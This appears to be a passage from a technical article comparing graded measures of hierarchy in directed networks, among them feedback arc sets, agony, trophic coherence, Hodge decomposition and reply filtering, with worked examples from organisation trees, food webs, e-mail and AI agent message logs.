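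Mones and colleagues tried to avoid distortion from reply messages by directing each link so that its source affects its target more than the reverse, a test that a routine acknowledgement would fail. Their Enron network of 156 people still had a global reaching centrality of only 0.038, slightly below the 0.044 of randomised networks with the same numbers of incoming and outgoing links. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Enron, a corporation with a chief executive and layers of vice presidents, had no more hierarchy than chance would produce.

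The hierarchy measured in food webs also depends on what the links record. When Mones and colleagues drew an arrow from each species to the ones it eats, they found extremely few loops, and the hierarchy scores were between 0.72 and 0.96. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues used ecological networks that trace flows, including recycling, and only about a quarter of the nodes were not part of a loop.

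## The case for grading loops by how much they carry

A middle position between ignoring loops and letting a single loop wipe out the score is to treat a loop as a real departure from hierarchy, but to lower the score only by the traffic it cancels. If a manager sends a thousand words down a link and one word comes back, the cycle accounts for two of the 1,001 words.

Two measures can grade loops by how much they carry. The minimum feedback arc set is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. Agony is the smallest total penalty that any ranking gives to links that go against it, with a larger penalty for links that climb more levels. Both work best when each link has a weight, such as the number of words it carries. If every weight is 1, they still produce scores but lose much of their advantage over flow hierarchy.

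### The lightest set of links to remove

List the members of a network from top to bottom in some order, and call a link backward if it runs from a later member to an earlier one. If W is the total weight of all links, then

F = the smallest total weight of backward links, over all possible orders

feedback-arc score = 1 − F / W

Zhou (2026) shows in *The optimal constant for minimum weight feedback arc sets in oriented graphs* that the formula, which uses orders, is equivalent to the definition, which uses removal. Removing the backward links of any order leaves only links that run down the list, and those cannot form a cycle. Conversely, a network without cycles always has an order in which every link runs down. After a feedback arc set is removed, the remaining network therefore has such an order, and only the removed links can run backward in it.

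*The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair, 2026) gives an example with four nodes and five links. Three of the links form the cycle 1 → 2 → 4 → 1, and the other two join nodes 2 and 3 in both directions. Flow hierarchy is 0 because every link lies on a cycle. Removing the links from 4 to 1 and from 3 to 2 breaks both cycles, so the feedback-arc score is 3/5, or 0.60.

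The feedback-arc score never falls below 0.5. Reversing a list swaps its forward and backward links, so either the list or its reverse has at most half the weight running backward. Zhou proved that if a network has no two-way pairs and no node has more than Δ links, F/W is at most 1/2 − √2/(6√Δ), which is the best possible guarantee of its kind. A ring of three people meets this limit exactly, at 1/3. With 100 links per node the limit is 0.476, so a dense network can score as little as about 0.52.

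When two people send each other equal amounts, exactly half the weight between them counts against the ranking, whichever of them comes first. The standard problem still requires ranking one ahead of the other. Akbari and colleagues object that this can produce an unjustified ranking, and propose a variant that can keep two-way links as a sign of equal rank. They apply it to university departments that hire each other's graduates.

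### Charging by the number of levels climbed

Removing a link costs the same whether it climbs one level or ten. Gupte, Shankar and colleagues (2011), in *Finding hierarchy in directed online social networks*, introduced agony to make longer climbs more expensive. Give each node v a level r(v), with 0 at the top and larger numbers further down. A link from u to v with weight w then costs

w × max(r(u) − r(v) + 1, 0)

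A link that goes down at least one level is free. A link between people on the same level costs its own weight, a link that climbs one level costs twice its weight, and so on. Agony, A, is the smallest total cost that any choice of levels can achieve, and

agony score = 1 − A / W

The measure has to penalise links within a level, though this may look harsh on colleagues who talk to each other. As *Why we live in hierarchies* points out, without this penalty, putting everybody on the same level would remove every violation. With it, a single level gives a total penalty of exactly W, so A is never more than W and the score stays between 0 and 1. The measure doesn't penalise links that skip levels on the way down, whereas trophic incoherence, a measure based on fitted levels, does.

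Agony is always at least twice F. We can turn the best ranking by levels into a list by putting the people on each level in some order or its reverse, whichever has less weight running backward. At most half the weight within a level then runs backward, and all of that level's internal weight was already counted in agony. Every link that climbs one or more levels added at least twice its weight. The agony score is therefore at most 2 × (feedback-arc score) − 1, a limit that rises from 0 to 1 as the feedback-arc score rises from 0.5 to 1.

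### Traffic that balances out

A network's minimum agony is the largest amount of its traffic that can cancel out, meaning that the amount entering every node equals the amount leaving it. The amount counted on each link can be anything up to the link's weight, and the total is summed over all links. If all weights are 1, the minimum agony is the number of links in the largest subgraph in which every node has as many incoming links as outgoing ones.

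Half of this result has a short proof. Balanced traffic always splits into cycles. The changes of level around a cycle add up to zero, so the sum of r(u) − r(v) + 1 over its links is just the number of links. A link's penalty is never below r(u) − r(v) + 1, because the formula only replaces negative values with zero. Every ranking's total penalty is therefore at least as large as the amount of any balanced traffic in the network.

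Gupte and colleagues showed that the two quantities are equal for unweighted networks. Tatti (2019), in *Tiers for peers*, proved the same for weighted networks by treating the weights as capacities on a flow. Finding the best ranking and finding the largest balanced flow are dual linear programs, so their optimal values are equal.

Balanced traffic uses only links on cycles, so the agony score is never lower than flow hierarchy, though it can be just as low. In the example from Akbari and colleagues, all five links balance at every node, so both scores are 0.

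### Why agony is easier to compute

Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Faster way to agony* (Tatti, 2019) notes that even getting within a factor of about 1.36 of the minimum is NP-hard. For a team of 15, a program can still find the minimum quickly by building the best order up from the best orders of smaller groups, because there are only 32,768 possible groups.

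For bigger networks, analysts use approximations. *Why we live in hierarchies* describes a greedy method by Eades and colleagues that builds the list from both ends. It repeatedly moves nodes without outgoing links from the network to the lowest open place on the list, and nodes without incoming links to the highest. When neither kind remains, it moves the node whose outgoing links most outnumber its incoming ones to the highest open place. In a network of N nodes and M links without two-way pairs, at most M/2 − N/6 links end up backward.

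The difference comes from the shape of the penalty. Letizia, Barucca and Lillo (2016), in *Resolution of ranking hierarchies in directed networks*, put both measures in one family, in which a link that climbs x levels has a penalty of (x + 1)^d. Setting d to 0 gives the feedback arc set, and setting it to 1 gives agony. At d = 1, the penalty for links that don't run down the hierarchy rises linearly with x, so minimising the total is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Linear programs can have fractional solutions, such as placing someone on level 2.4, but Tatti shows that the constraints here always allow a best solution in whole levels.

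Tatti proved that the best ranking can also be found in polynomial time when the penalty rises ever more steeply with the climb. When the penalty flattens out, as the square root of x + 1 does, the problem is NP-hard. This is a drawback because Letizia and colleagues expect penalties of this kind, with d between 0 and 1, to recover weak hierarchies better than agony does.

### Finding the ranking

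Gupte and colleagues' algorithm finds the largest balanced subgraph and then derives the levels from it. It works as follows for an unweighted network.

1. Give every link a value of −1.
2. Look for a cycle whose values add up to less than zero.
3. Reverse every link on that cycle and change the sign of its value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such cycle remains. The links that now point the opposite way from where they started form the largest balanced subgraph.
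5. Put everyone on level 0. For each link from u to v as it now points, with value c, move v down to level r(u) − c if v is above that level. Repeat until nobody moves.

In the six-person drawing from the first section, step 2 finds the cycle B → C → D → B, whose values add up to −3. After the reversal no negative cycle is left, so agony is 3 and the score is 0.50, the same as flow hierarchy. The feedback-arc score is 0.83, since removing the link from D to B leaves no cycles.

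Step 5 puts A, C and D on level 0 and B, E and F on level 1, although C takes instructions from B. The links from B to C and from C to D then add 2 and 1 to the agony. Keeping B, C and D in the chart's order also adds 3, all from the link from D to B, so the two rankings tie. If the link from D to B carried even slightly less than the others, the chart's order alone would have the lowest agony.

Each round of the algorithm adds at least one link to the balanced subgraph, so there are at most m rounds for m links. Searching for a negative cycle among n nodes takes time proportional to nm, and the total is proportional to nm².

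Tatti cut this to m² by improving the ranking and the balanced subgraph together. The method starts with a balanced subgraph that no further cycle can extend, and a ranking whose backward links all belong to that subgraph. It then looks for a link in the subgraph that drops by more than one level, and moves its upper end down to close the gap, which may push other nodes down. If these moves stop before reaching the link's lower end, agony has fallen. If they reach it, the path they followed is a detour that makes the balanced subgraph larger. When no link in the subgraph drops by more than one level, the two totals are equal and both are optimal.

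Tatti's algorithm took two minutes on an e-mail network with 418,956 links, while the earlier algorithm took three hours and 45 minutes. On a web network with 5.1 million links, Tatti's took about two and a half hours, and Tatti stopped the earlier one after a day. Users can also stop Tatti's algorithm early, because the balanced subgraph found so far puts a limit on how far the current ranking can be from the best. The e-mail network had an agony of 120,874, which gives a score of 0.71.

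*Tiers for peers* extends the method to weighted links, with a running time proportional to m log n × (m + n log n). It also lets the user cap the number of levels, and includes a faster approximate method that repeatedly splits the nodes into an upper and a lower group. When several rankings tie, Tatti picks the one that places everyone as high as possible. This ranking is unique and uses the fewest levels, but in the six-person drawing it gives the odd result of putting C and D beside A.

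### How much a back-link can cancel

The balanced-traffic result puts a limit on the damage from back-links. Suppose the forward links form no cycle and their longest path has L links. Now add back-links with total weight B. Any cycle has to use at least one back-link, and between one back-link and the next it can follow at most L forward links. Each unit of traffic on a back-link therefore balances at most L forward units plus itself, so

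A ≤ B(L + 1)

and the agony score is at least 1 − B(L + 1)/W. For the feedback arc set the limit is simply B, because removing all the back-links leaves no cycle. As B shrinks to zero, both scores return smoothly to 1, while flow hierarchy jumps.

In the 15-node tree with one worker reporting to the director, where every forward link has weight 1 and the report has weight 0.01, weighted flow hierarchy is 0.785. The longest path has three links, so agony is 0.04 and the agony score is 0.997. Extra commands don't lower the agony score either, because adding traffic to a link that already runs down the best ranking increases W without changing agony. If the report has weight 1 and the director sends ten times as much to the division head above that worker, weighted flow hierarchy falls from 0.73 to 0.46, but the agony score rises from 0.73 to 0.83.

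Replies to the immediate superior are simpler still. If every link in a tree of n nodes carries 1 and gets a reply of weight e, with e no more than 1, the only cycles are the pairs. Each pair balances e in both directions. The total weight is (n − 1)(1 + e), F is (n − 1)e and A is (n − 1)2e, so

feedback-arc score = 1 / (1 + e)

agony score = (1 − e) / (1 + e)

For a tree of any size, these two values are 0.909 and 0.818 at e = 0.1, while flow hierarchy is 0. When instructions are a thousand words long and replies are one word, the values are 0.999 and 0.998.

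| Network | Flow hierarchy (weighted) | Agony score | Feedback-arc score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of 10, last person reports to the first, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Chain of 10, same report, weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of 10, each instructing everyone below, last reports to the first, weight 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Tree of 15, all workers send to one editor, who reports to the director, weight 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
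| Tree of 15, everyone replies, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tree of 15, everyone replies, weight 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The dense ranking and the tree with an editor recover most of their score even with full-weight back-links, because one report can balance only a single path and these networks have many other links. A chain is only a single path, so its agony score is still 0.

Most of the other cases depend on the choice of weights. If the analyst counts messages and every instruction gets one acknowledgement, e is 1 and the agony score of a tree is again 0. Counting words makes e small for acknowledgements, but not for reports. If workers return ten words for every word of instruction, e is 10. The agony score is then (e − 1)/(e + 1) = 0.818, the same as for e = 0.1, but the best ranking is the organisation chart upside down.

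### When the best ranking is upside down

The ranking can also reverse when no single report is heavier than an instruction. Suppose all eight workers in the 15-node tree report to the director, and every link has weight 1. The director has only two outgoing links, so at most two units of flow can pass through it, each along a cycle of four links. Agony is therefore 8, and the score is 14/22, or 0.636.

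The ranking that achieves this puts the division heads at the top, then the team leaders, then the workers, and the director at the bottom. All eight reports now run down the ranking and add no penalty. The director's two instructions each go up three levels and add a penalty of 4. The organisation chart would have a total penalty of 32, because each report goes up three levels. Putting everybody on one level gives a lower total, 22.

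| Workers reporting to the director | Flow hierarchy | Agony score | Director's place in the best ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | top |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | top, tied with other rankings |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | top, tied with other rankings |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.556 | below the workers who report |
| 8 | 0 | 0.636 | below everyone |

The agony score falls until two workers report and then rises again. By the score alone, the last six reports make the organisation more hierarchical. In a sense they do, but the hierarchy is one of reporting, with the director receiving the reports.

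Weights delay the problem but don't remove it. If each of the eight reports has weight w, the chart is the best ranking as long as w is below 0.25, because the director then receives less total weight than the two units sent out. The score is 0.50 at w = 0.25 and rises as w increases. Above the same value, the feedback arc set switches from the eight reports to the two instructions, because the instructions are then lighter.

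Letizia and colleagues found a similar failure in large random networks. They divided the nodes into ordered classes of equal size and added back-links at random. In what they call a military-like hierarchy, forward links go only from each class to the next. With 32 classes and half of all possible forward links present, an upside-down ranking with just two classes scores higher than the true one once the probability of a back-link exceeds 0.0028. At that point, only about 9% of links don't run forward. But the penalty for a random back-link in a hierarchy that deep averages about 11 times the link's weight, so the true ranking already scores close to 0. In simulations with a back-link probability of 0.002, the highest-scoring ranking was already partly inverted.

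The other case allows forward links to any lower class, and an inverted ranking never scores best there. With the same number of classes, neighbouring classes start to merge when about 0.3% of links do not run forward. The score is still about 0.96 at that point, so the number of levels becomes unreliable well before the score does. Running agony again inside each merged class recovers some of the lost levels.

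Letizia and colleagues found no inversion in either case when they used the flat penalty of the feedback arc set. However, their classes are all the same size, so this result doesn't cover imbalances like the one in the tree, which has one director and eight workers.

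## The case for fitting levels or netting out two-way traffic

Trophic coherence fits a level to every node and measures how closely each link comes to dropping exactly one level. It is stricter than agony because it also penalises links that skip levels on the way down, and its penalty for a climb grows faster. Netting cancels the traffic that two people send each other, then checks whether the remainder has a consistent direction. The two methods are closely related, but they give very different scores to a tree full of replies and to a chain with one long back-link.

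### Fitting a level to every node

Ecologists assign species to trophic levels, with plants at the bottom, herbivores above them and carnivores higher still. MacKay, Johnson and Sansom (2020), in *How directed is a directed network?*, redefined these levels so that they exist for any directed network. Let h(n) be the level of node n, and w(m,n) the weight of the link from m to n. The best levels are the ones that minimise

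F(h) = Σ w(m,n) × (h(n) − h(m) − 1)² / Σ w(m,n)

where both sums run over all links. The smallest possible value, F₀, is the trophic incoherence, and 1 − F₀ is the trophic coherence. In a food web the links run upwards, from prey to predator. In a chain of command the level numbers grow on the way down, as they did for agony.

Because the penalty is a square, finding the minimum only takes one linear equation per node:

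(in(n) + out(n)) × h(n) − Σ (w(m,n) + w(n,m)) × h(m) = in(n) − out(n)

Here in(n) and out(n) are the total weights that n receives and sends, and the sum runs over all other nodes m. The equation sets each person's level to a weighted average of the positions one level below each person who writes to them and one level above each person they write to. Adding the same number to every level makes no difference, so the analyst sets one person's level to 0 and solves for the rest.

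In the six-person drawing from the first section, A is on level 0, B, C, D and F are on level 1, and E is on level 2. Three links drop exactly one level, and the three links on the cycle connect people on the same level. Coherence is therefore 0.50, the same as flow hierarchy.

F₀ is 0 only if every link drops exactly one level. If all nodes are on the same level, every link misses that drop by 1 and F is 1, so F₀ can't be higher than 1. It reaches 1 when every node sends as much as it receives, because the right-hand side of every equation is then 0 and equal levels solve them all. Every link in such a network lies on a cycle, since whatever flows out of a node must eventually come back.

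A coherence of 0 therefore implies a flow hierarchy of 0, but a flow hierarchy of 0 does not imply a coherence of 0. MacKay and colleagues looked at sales between sectors of the American and Saudi economies. Every sector both buys from and sells to every other, so flow hierarchy is 0 for both countries. Coherence is 0.37 for the United States and 0.54 for Saudi Arabia, with finance near the supplying end in both.

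Coherence also equals the weighted average drop per link, which makes small cases easy to work out by hand. Rescaling the best-fitting levels by the same factor can't improve the fit, so the average drop must equal the average squared drop. Substituting this into the formula for F gives F₀ = 1 − average drop.

Several other methods use nearly the same fit. *Influence and Influenceability* (2022) points to SpringRank, a ranking method that treats links as springs and minimises their energy. *Product-level value chains from firm data* (2025) used the levels of MacKay and colleagues to study trade along value chains, and *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) applied their incoherence measure to brain models.

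### Why the older definition needed a source

The older definition from ecology puts each node one level beyond the average level of the nodes that link to it. As a starting point, it fixes the level of all *basal* nodes, those with no incoming links. Without a basal node, the equations contradict each other. In a ring of three people, each would have to be one level beyond the person before, which would put the first person three levels beyond themself.

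The only basal node in a tree of command is its root, the director. A single acknowledgement sent to the director gives the root an incoming link, which leaves no basal node from which to measure levels. Domínguez-García and colleagues handled this by finding the smallest group that receives no links from outside and treating it as one basal node. But if everyone replies, the only such group is the whole organisation, so everybody is on level 0.

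The old requirement for basal nodes still causes problems. *Directionality measures in evolutionary ecological networks* (2025) abandoned trophic incoherence because its simulated ecosystems often had none, and counted closed triangles as a rough substitute. The 2020 definition would have avoided this problem.

Fitting levels has two other advantages for message logs. Reversing every link turns the levels upside down but, as with flow hierarchy, leaves the score unchanged. The levels also seem to change little when the record is incomplete. MacKay and colleagues computed levels for firms within two steps of General Motors, using samples that reached three, four, five and seven steps out, and the levels settled quickly as the sample grew.

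### Replies in a tree

Suppose every link in a tree has weight 1 and gets a reply of weight e. The instruction should drop one level and so should the reply, but they run in opposite directions. The best compromise is a gap of (1 − e)/(1 + e) levels between superior and subordinate. Averaging the drop over both links gives

trophic coherence = ((1 − e) / (1 + e))²

for a tree of any size or shape. At e = 0.1 it is 0.669.

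On a tree with replies, coherence is the square of the agony score, so part of the difference between the two measures is only a matter of scale. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* (2024) uses the square root of coherence as its measure of directedness, which would match the agony score exactly on such a tree.

### Why one long back-link does so much damage

A chain separates the measures much more. If a chain has k forward links of weight 1 and one link of weight e from the bottom to the top, then

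trophic coherence = k(1 − e)² / ((k + e)(1 + ke))

With ten people and a back-link of weight 0.1, coherence is only 0.422, while the agony score is 0.890 and the feedback-arc score is 0.989.

This happens because the penalty grows with the square of the miss. On the levels of the organisation chart, the back-link climbs nine levels when it should drop one, so it misses by ten. Squaring that and multiplying by the link's weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 10. Putting everybody on a single level would give a lower penalty, 9.1. The best fit is between the two and shrinks each step of the chain from one level to 0.47. The nine instructions then have a combined penalty of 2.5, although nothing about them has changed, and the back-link has a penalty of 2.8. Agony gives the back-link a penalty of 1 for the whole climb, and the feedback arc set gives it 0.1.

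MacKay and colleagues compare the levels to voltages in a circuit, with each link's weight as its conductance. This makes the result less surprising, because nine links in a row conduct only a ninth as well as one, so a back-link of 0.1 conducts almost as well as the entire chain. In a chain of 1,000 people, a back-link of 0.01 lowers coherence to 0.09, while the agony score stays at 0.99.

Coherence can never be higher than the agony score. The largest amount of traffic that balances at every node equals the agony. The drops along this balanced traffic cancel out, so the traffic misses the one-level target by exactly 1 on average. Because an average of squares is at least the square of the average, the squared misses add up to at least the agony.

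Short cycles distort the score much less in a large network. Rajpal, Expert and Vasiliauskaitė (2025), in *Directed Cycles as Higher-Order Units of Information Processing in Complex Networks*, added a single small cycle to random networks and found that incoherence rose markedly in small networks and progressively less in larger ones. Whether a message graph behaves like their networks or like the chain depends on how many levels up its back-links go.

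### Shortcuts and inverted levels

Coherence also falls when downward links skip levels. If A instructs B and C, and B also instructs C, there is no cycle, but the three links can't all drop exactly one level. F₀ is 1/9 and coherence is 0.89. In the ranking of ten, where each person instructs everyone below, coherence is 0.73 even though the order is perfect. In the 15-node tree, coherence falls from 1 to 0.82 if the director also writes to all eight workers, and the best fit puts the director at the same level as the division heads. Flow hierarchy and the agony score both stay at 1.

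Homs-Dones and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in a measure of loops. In their comparison of real networks, incoherence rose with the share of traffic that circulates, but it also varied a good deal among food webs with no cycles. The objection matters less when the goal is to measure layering, because a director who bypasses two levels of management does weaken the layering.

MacKay and colleagues allow each link to have its own target drop, which can remove the penalty for shortcuts. For the A, B and C example, they suggest a target of 1/2 for each link of the indirect route and 1 for the direct link. Someone has to choose each link's target, because the weights don't contain that information.

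Fitted levels can also turn an organisation's ranking upside down, and they do so at a lower weight of upward links than agony does. If all eight workers in the 15-node tree report to the director, each with weight w, fitted levels place the director below the division heads once w exceeds 1/9, while agony keeps the chart's ranking up to w = 1/4. At w = 1, fitted levels put the director at the very bottom, and coherence is 0.27.

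The number of links with a zero or negative drop is an upper limit on the smallest number of links whose removal leaves no cycle. MacKay and colleagues, who call that smallest number "agony" (other papers use the word differently), count only links with a negative drop. Their limit fails for a ring, where all the levels are equal and no link has a negative drop, but one link must still be removed.

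### Cancelling what runs both ways

Netting subtracts the smaller flow from the larger between each pair of nodes. If a manager sends a subordinate 1,000 words and gets one back, the net flow is 999 words from manager to subordinate. *Urban spatial structures from human flow by Hodge–Kodaira decomposition* nets trips between places, so that trips in opposite directions cancel out, and *Money flow network among firms’ accounts in a regional bank of Japan* nets bank transfers.

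Netting leaves longer cycles untouched. A ring of three people has no two-way pair, so there is nothing to subtract. Both papers therefore go on to a second step, the Hodge decomposition, which splits the net flow into two parts:

1. a *gradient* flow, in which the flow between two people is proportional to the difference in their levels;
2. a *circular* flow, which brings as much into every node as it takes out.

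A least-squares fit finds the levels, and whatever they fail to explain is the circular flow. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced the method to rank alternatives from voters' scores, where a circular part means that the comparisons contradict each other. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the net flow, so the gradient's share of the total is a score between 0 and 1:

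Hodge share = Σ (gradient flow)² / Σ (net flow)²

On a tree, this score is 1 for any unequal traffic. A tree has no loops even when the direction of its links is ignored, so the levels can match the net flow in every pair exactly. The score is still 1 if replies carry 99.9% as much traffic as instructions, or if half the subordinates send more than they receive. If traffic is perfectly balanced, every net flow is 0 and the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

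Netting out two-way traffic removes the distortion caused by replies. But a tree scores 1 whichever way the traffic runs, so that score is no evidence of a chain of command.

Deleting two-way pairs is a cruder version of the same idea. Csikos (2026), in *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)*, removes both links of every such pair before measuring loops, regardless of how much each link carries. One part of the score is the share of the remaining links that need not be deleted to break every cycle. In a tree where everyone replies, no links remain, so this part is 0/0 too, even if each reply is a single word.

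### The hidden choice in the Hodge decomposition

The gradient flow between two people is their difference in level multiplied by a conductance, which the analyst has to choose. *Causal Hierarchy in the Financial Market Network* (2024) calls a conductance of 1 for every linked pair the standard choice. Homs-Dones and colleagues complain that papers rarely mention which conductances they use, although each choice produces a different decomposition.

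For the ten-person chain with a back-link of 0.1, the result depends on the choice of conductances. With equal conductances, the Hodge share is 0.081. It rises only toward 0.10 as the back-link's weight approaches 0, then jumps to 1 when the link disappears. This is because the fit treats the tiny flow between the top and bottom person as evidence that they are on nearly the same level, and counts it as much as any instruction.

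If each pair's conductance is its total traffic, the share rises to 0.422. (The squares in the formula then have to be divided by the conductances.) That is exactly the trophic coherence, and the match is no accident. With this choice,

trophic coherence = Hodge share × one-sidedness

where one-sidedness is the sum of (net flow)²/(total flow) over all pairs, divided by the total weight of the network. It is 1 if no pair has traffic both ways and 0 if every pair is balanced. On the chain, one-sidedness is 1 and the long loop does all the damage. On a tree with replies, the Hodge share is 1 and the whole loss comes from the two-way pairs.

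A third choice is to divide each pair's net flow by its total flow before fitting the levels with equal conductances, as Nakatani and Aoki (2026) do in *Disentangling Large-Scale Supply Networks*. Every one-way link then counts as 1, whatever its volume. The chain with a back-link becomes a ring of ten equal flows, so it scores 0 however light the back-link is. Flow hierarchy has the same problem, which graded measures were meant to solve.

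Their normalisation may suit supply networks, where a small but essential supplier matters as much as a large one. They applied it to about 630,000 Japanese firms and split the network into 27 clusters. The share was at least 0.71 in every cluster but one. That cluster, with a share of about 0.53, has some 98,000 firms, including the large car makers, and probably contains several intertwined supply chains. The share for the whole network was lower than for the other 26 clusters, so a network with a modest overall score can contain clusters with clearer hierarchies.

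### All the graded measures side by side

The table shows every measure for the tree in which everyone replies and for the ten-person chain with one link from bottom to top. Forward links have weight 1. Flow hierarchy is 0 in all six rows.

| Network and back-link weight | Feedback-arc score | Agony score | Trophic coherence | Hodge share, traffic as conductance | Hodge share, equal conductances | Hodge share, normalised flows |
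| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree, replies of 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree, replies of 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.669 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree, replies of 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Chain, back-link of 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Chain, back-link of 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.890 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Chain, back-link of 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

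At a weight of 0.1, the feedback-arc and agony scores are higher for the chain than for the tree, because the chain has only one back-link and the tree has a reply to every instruction. Trophic coherence is higher for the tree, because the chain's back-link goes up nine levels and each reply goes up only one. The tree's lead is even larger on all three Hodge shares, because its replies do not affect them.

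The right measure depends on what the analyst counts as a departure from hierarchy. Only loops lower the feedback-arc and agony scores, and long loops lower the agony score more. Trophic coherence is highest when every link spans one level, so it suits an analyst who regards a worker's direct line to the director as a bigger exception than a reply to a team leader. A Hodge share suits an analyst who cares only about the net direction of traffic, provided that the conductances are reported with the score.

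## The case for keeping only messages that carry authority

The third response to a low score is to keep the formula and change the network. On this view, flow hierarchy and Krackhardt's score work as intended, but the analyst has mistakenly drawn an instruction and the reply "done" as the same kind of link. The remedy is to filter the log before building the network, keeping only messages that carry authority.

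### An order and the talk around it

Everett and Krackhardt point out that a link in an advice network shows only who defers to whom. Someone who wants advice has to describe the problem before getting a solution, so messages go both ways. Military orders are an exception, because the message and the authority go in the same direction.

They mention the option of treating communication as a separate network from advice or line management. They add that communication often doesn't follow the line of command at all, but that each line-management tie can be expected to produce some two-way talk. A message graph shows this communication network. It contains the authority links, a reverse link for most of them, and links between people who have no authority over each other.

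Everett and Krackhardt conclude that the right conditions for a tree depend on the relation. They ask whether communication flows against the links, and whether keeping up a two-way relation costs more than a one-way one. Their answers use two new measures. *Reachable connectedness* replaces the test that the network hangs together in one piece:

reachable connectedness = 1 − (V − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of people and V is the smallest number of them who can between them reach everybody. *Digraph efficiency* counts links instead of linked pairs. For a network in one piece, it is 1 minus the number of links beyond n − 1, divided by the largest possible excess, (n − 1)². They also relax the least-upper-bound condition, so that any two people need only have some common superior.

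The last column of the table applies each set to the 15-node tree in which everyone replies to their superior.

| Does communication flow against the links? | Does a two-way relation cost more? | Conditions | Examples | Scores for the tree with replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not assumed | Possibly | Reachable connectedness, digraph efficiency | Formal charts, dominance among animals | 1, 0.93 |
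| Yes | Yes | Connectedness, digraph efficiency, common superior | Couriered documents, conversations put into writing | 1, 0.93, 1 |
| Not always | No | Reachable connectedness, efficiency, hierarchy | Paramilitary groups, senior consultants and junior doctors | 1, 1, 0 |
| Yes | No | Connectedness, hierarchy, efficiency, common superior | Informal organisations | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The first two sets leave out the hierarchy condition. Under them, 14 replies lower the tree's score on one measure by only 0.07, but a ring of ten people with nobody in charge also scores high, with 1 on reachable connectedness and 0.99 on digraph efficiency. Everett and Krackhardt meant their sets for links that already represent one relation, so an analyst with a message log still has to extract that relation.

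### Thresholds and the disparity filter

The crudest filter is to require a minimum number of messages per link. This removes stray contacts but can't separate instructions from acknowledgements. If every instruction gets one acknowledgement, the two links between a manager and a subordinate have equal counts, so any threshold keeps both or drops both.

A single threshold for the whole network also removes parts where the links have low weights. The manual for the R package *backbone* (2022) illustrates this with a small hub-and-spoke network whose links differ widely in weight. Keeping only links heavier than average destroys the hub-and-spoke pattern.

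Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, designed the disparity filter to avoid this. It compares each link with the other links of the same node. Suppose a node has k links, and one of them carries a share p of the node's total weight. If chance alone divided the total, like a stick broken at k − 1 random points, the probability that this link would get a share of at least p is

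α = (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The filter keeps a link if α is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, for either the sender or the recipient. In a directed network, it compares the link with the sender's other outgoing links and the recipient's other incoming links. If one of them has no other links in the relevant direction, the filter uses only the test at the other end.

At the 0.05 level, a link from a sender with two recipients passes at the sender's end only if it carries more than 95% of the sender's outgoing traffic. With ten recipients, 28% is enough. On a network of American airports, the filter kept 17% of the links but 66% of the airports and 83% of the passengers. A global threshold that kept a similar amount of traffic lost most of the airports.

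The results are worse on a chain of command. In the earlier 15-node tree, with instructions of 100 words and replies of one word, all 14 replies fail the test. The six instructions to division heads and team leaders pass, because each makes up 98% of what its recipient receives. But a worker has only one incoming link, so the test has to use the team leader's outgoing links. Each leader divides the words equally between two workers, so all eight instructions to workers fail. The remaining network is a perfect tree with a score of 1, but it contains only seven people and excludes all the workers.

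If the analyst counts messages instead of words, no link passes the filter and the network is empty. Serrano and colleagues accept that critics could say the filter works only where weights are very uneven, both across the network and around individual nodes. A manager who treats subordinates alike gives the links to them similar weights.

The filter can also favour reports. Coscia notes that it tends to produce highly centralised networks, because almost all of New York's links stand out for the smaller towns at the other end, even though few stand out among New York's own links. If a worker sends the director a 1,000-word report and two colleagues ten words each, the report makes up 98% of the worker's outgoing traffic, so the filter keeps it.

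### Filtering by length

Length is another easy test. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, point out that every message an AI agent reads uses tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and takes up limited memory. In their model, a reply can be anything from a bare yes or no to a full disclosure of private information. Dropping short messages would remove the bare replies but keep the full disclosures, and it would also remove short orders such as "stop".

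### Pairing replies with requests

A more direct method is to match each reply to the message it answers and drop the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a message format for AI agents that makes this easy. Every message has its own identifier and an optional *reply_to* field for the identifier of the message it answers, so an analyst can drop every message that has a *reply_to* value.

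Roitman also describes an audit log for A2A, an open protocol that lets one agent delegate tasks to another. The entry for each task lists the agent that delegated it, the agent that did the work, the outcome, and the larger task it was part of. A network drawn from these entries has one link per delegation, and returned results never become links.

In one of Roitman's code examples, a supervisor hands work to a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, and the program returns control to the supervisor after each step. All eight links lie on two-link cycles, so both hierarchy scores are 0. Without the four return links, the team is a star and both scores are 1.

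Without identifiers, an analyst can use timing, treating a message from B to A as a reply if A wrote to B shortly before. This assumes that replies come promptly. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) explains that in A2A, a call returns at once and updates on the task arrive later. A call and its updates can therefore be far apart in the log.

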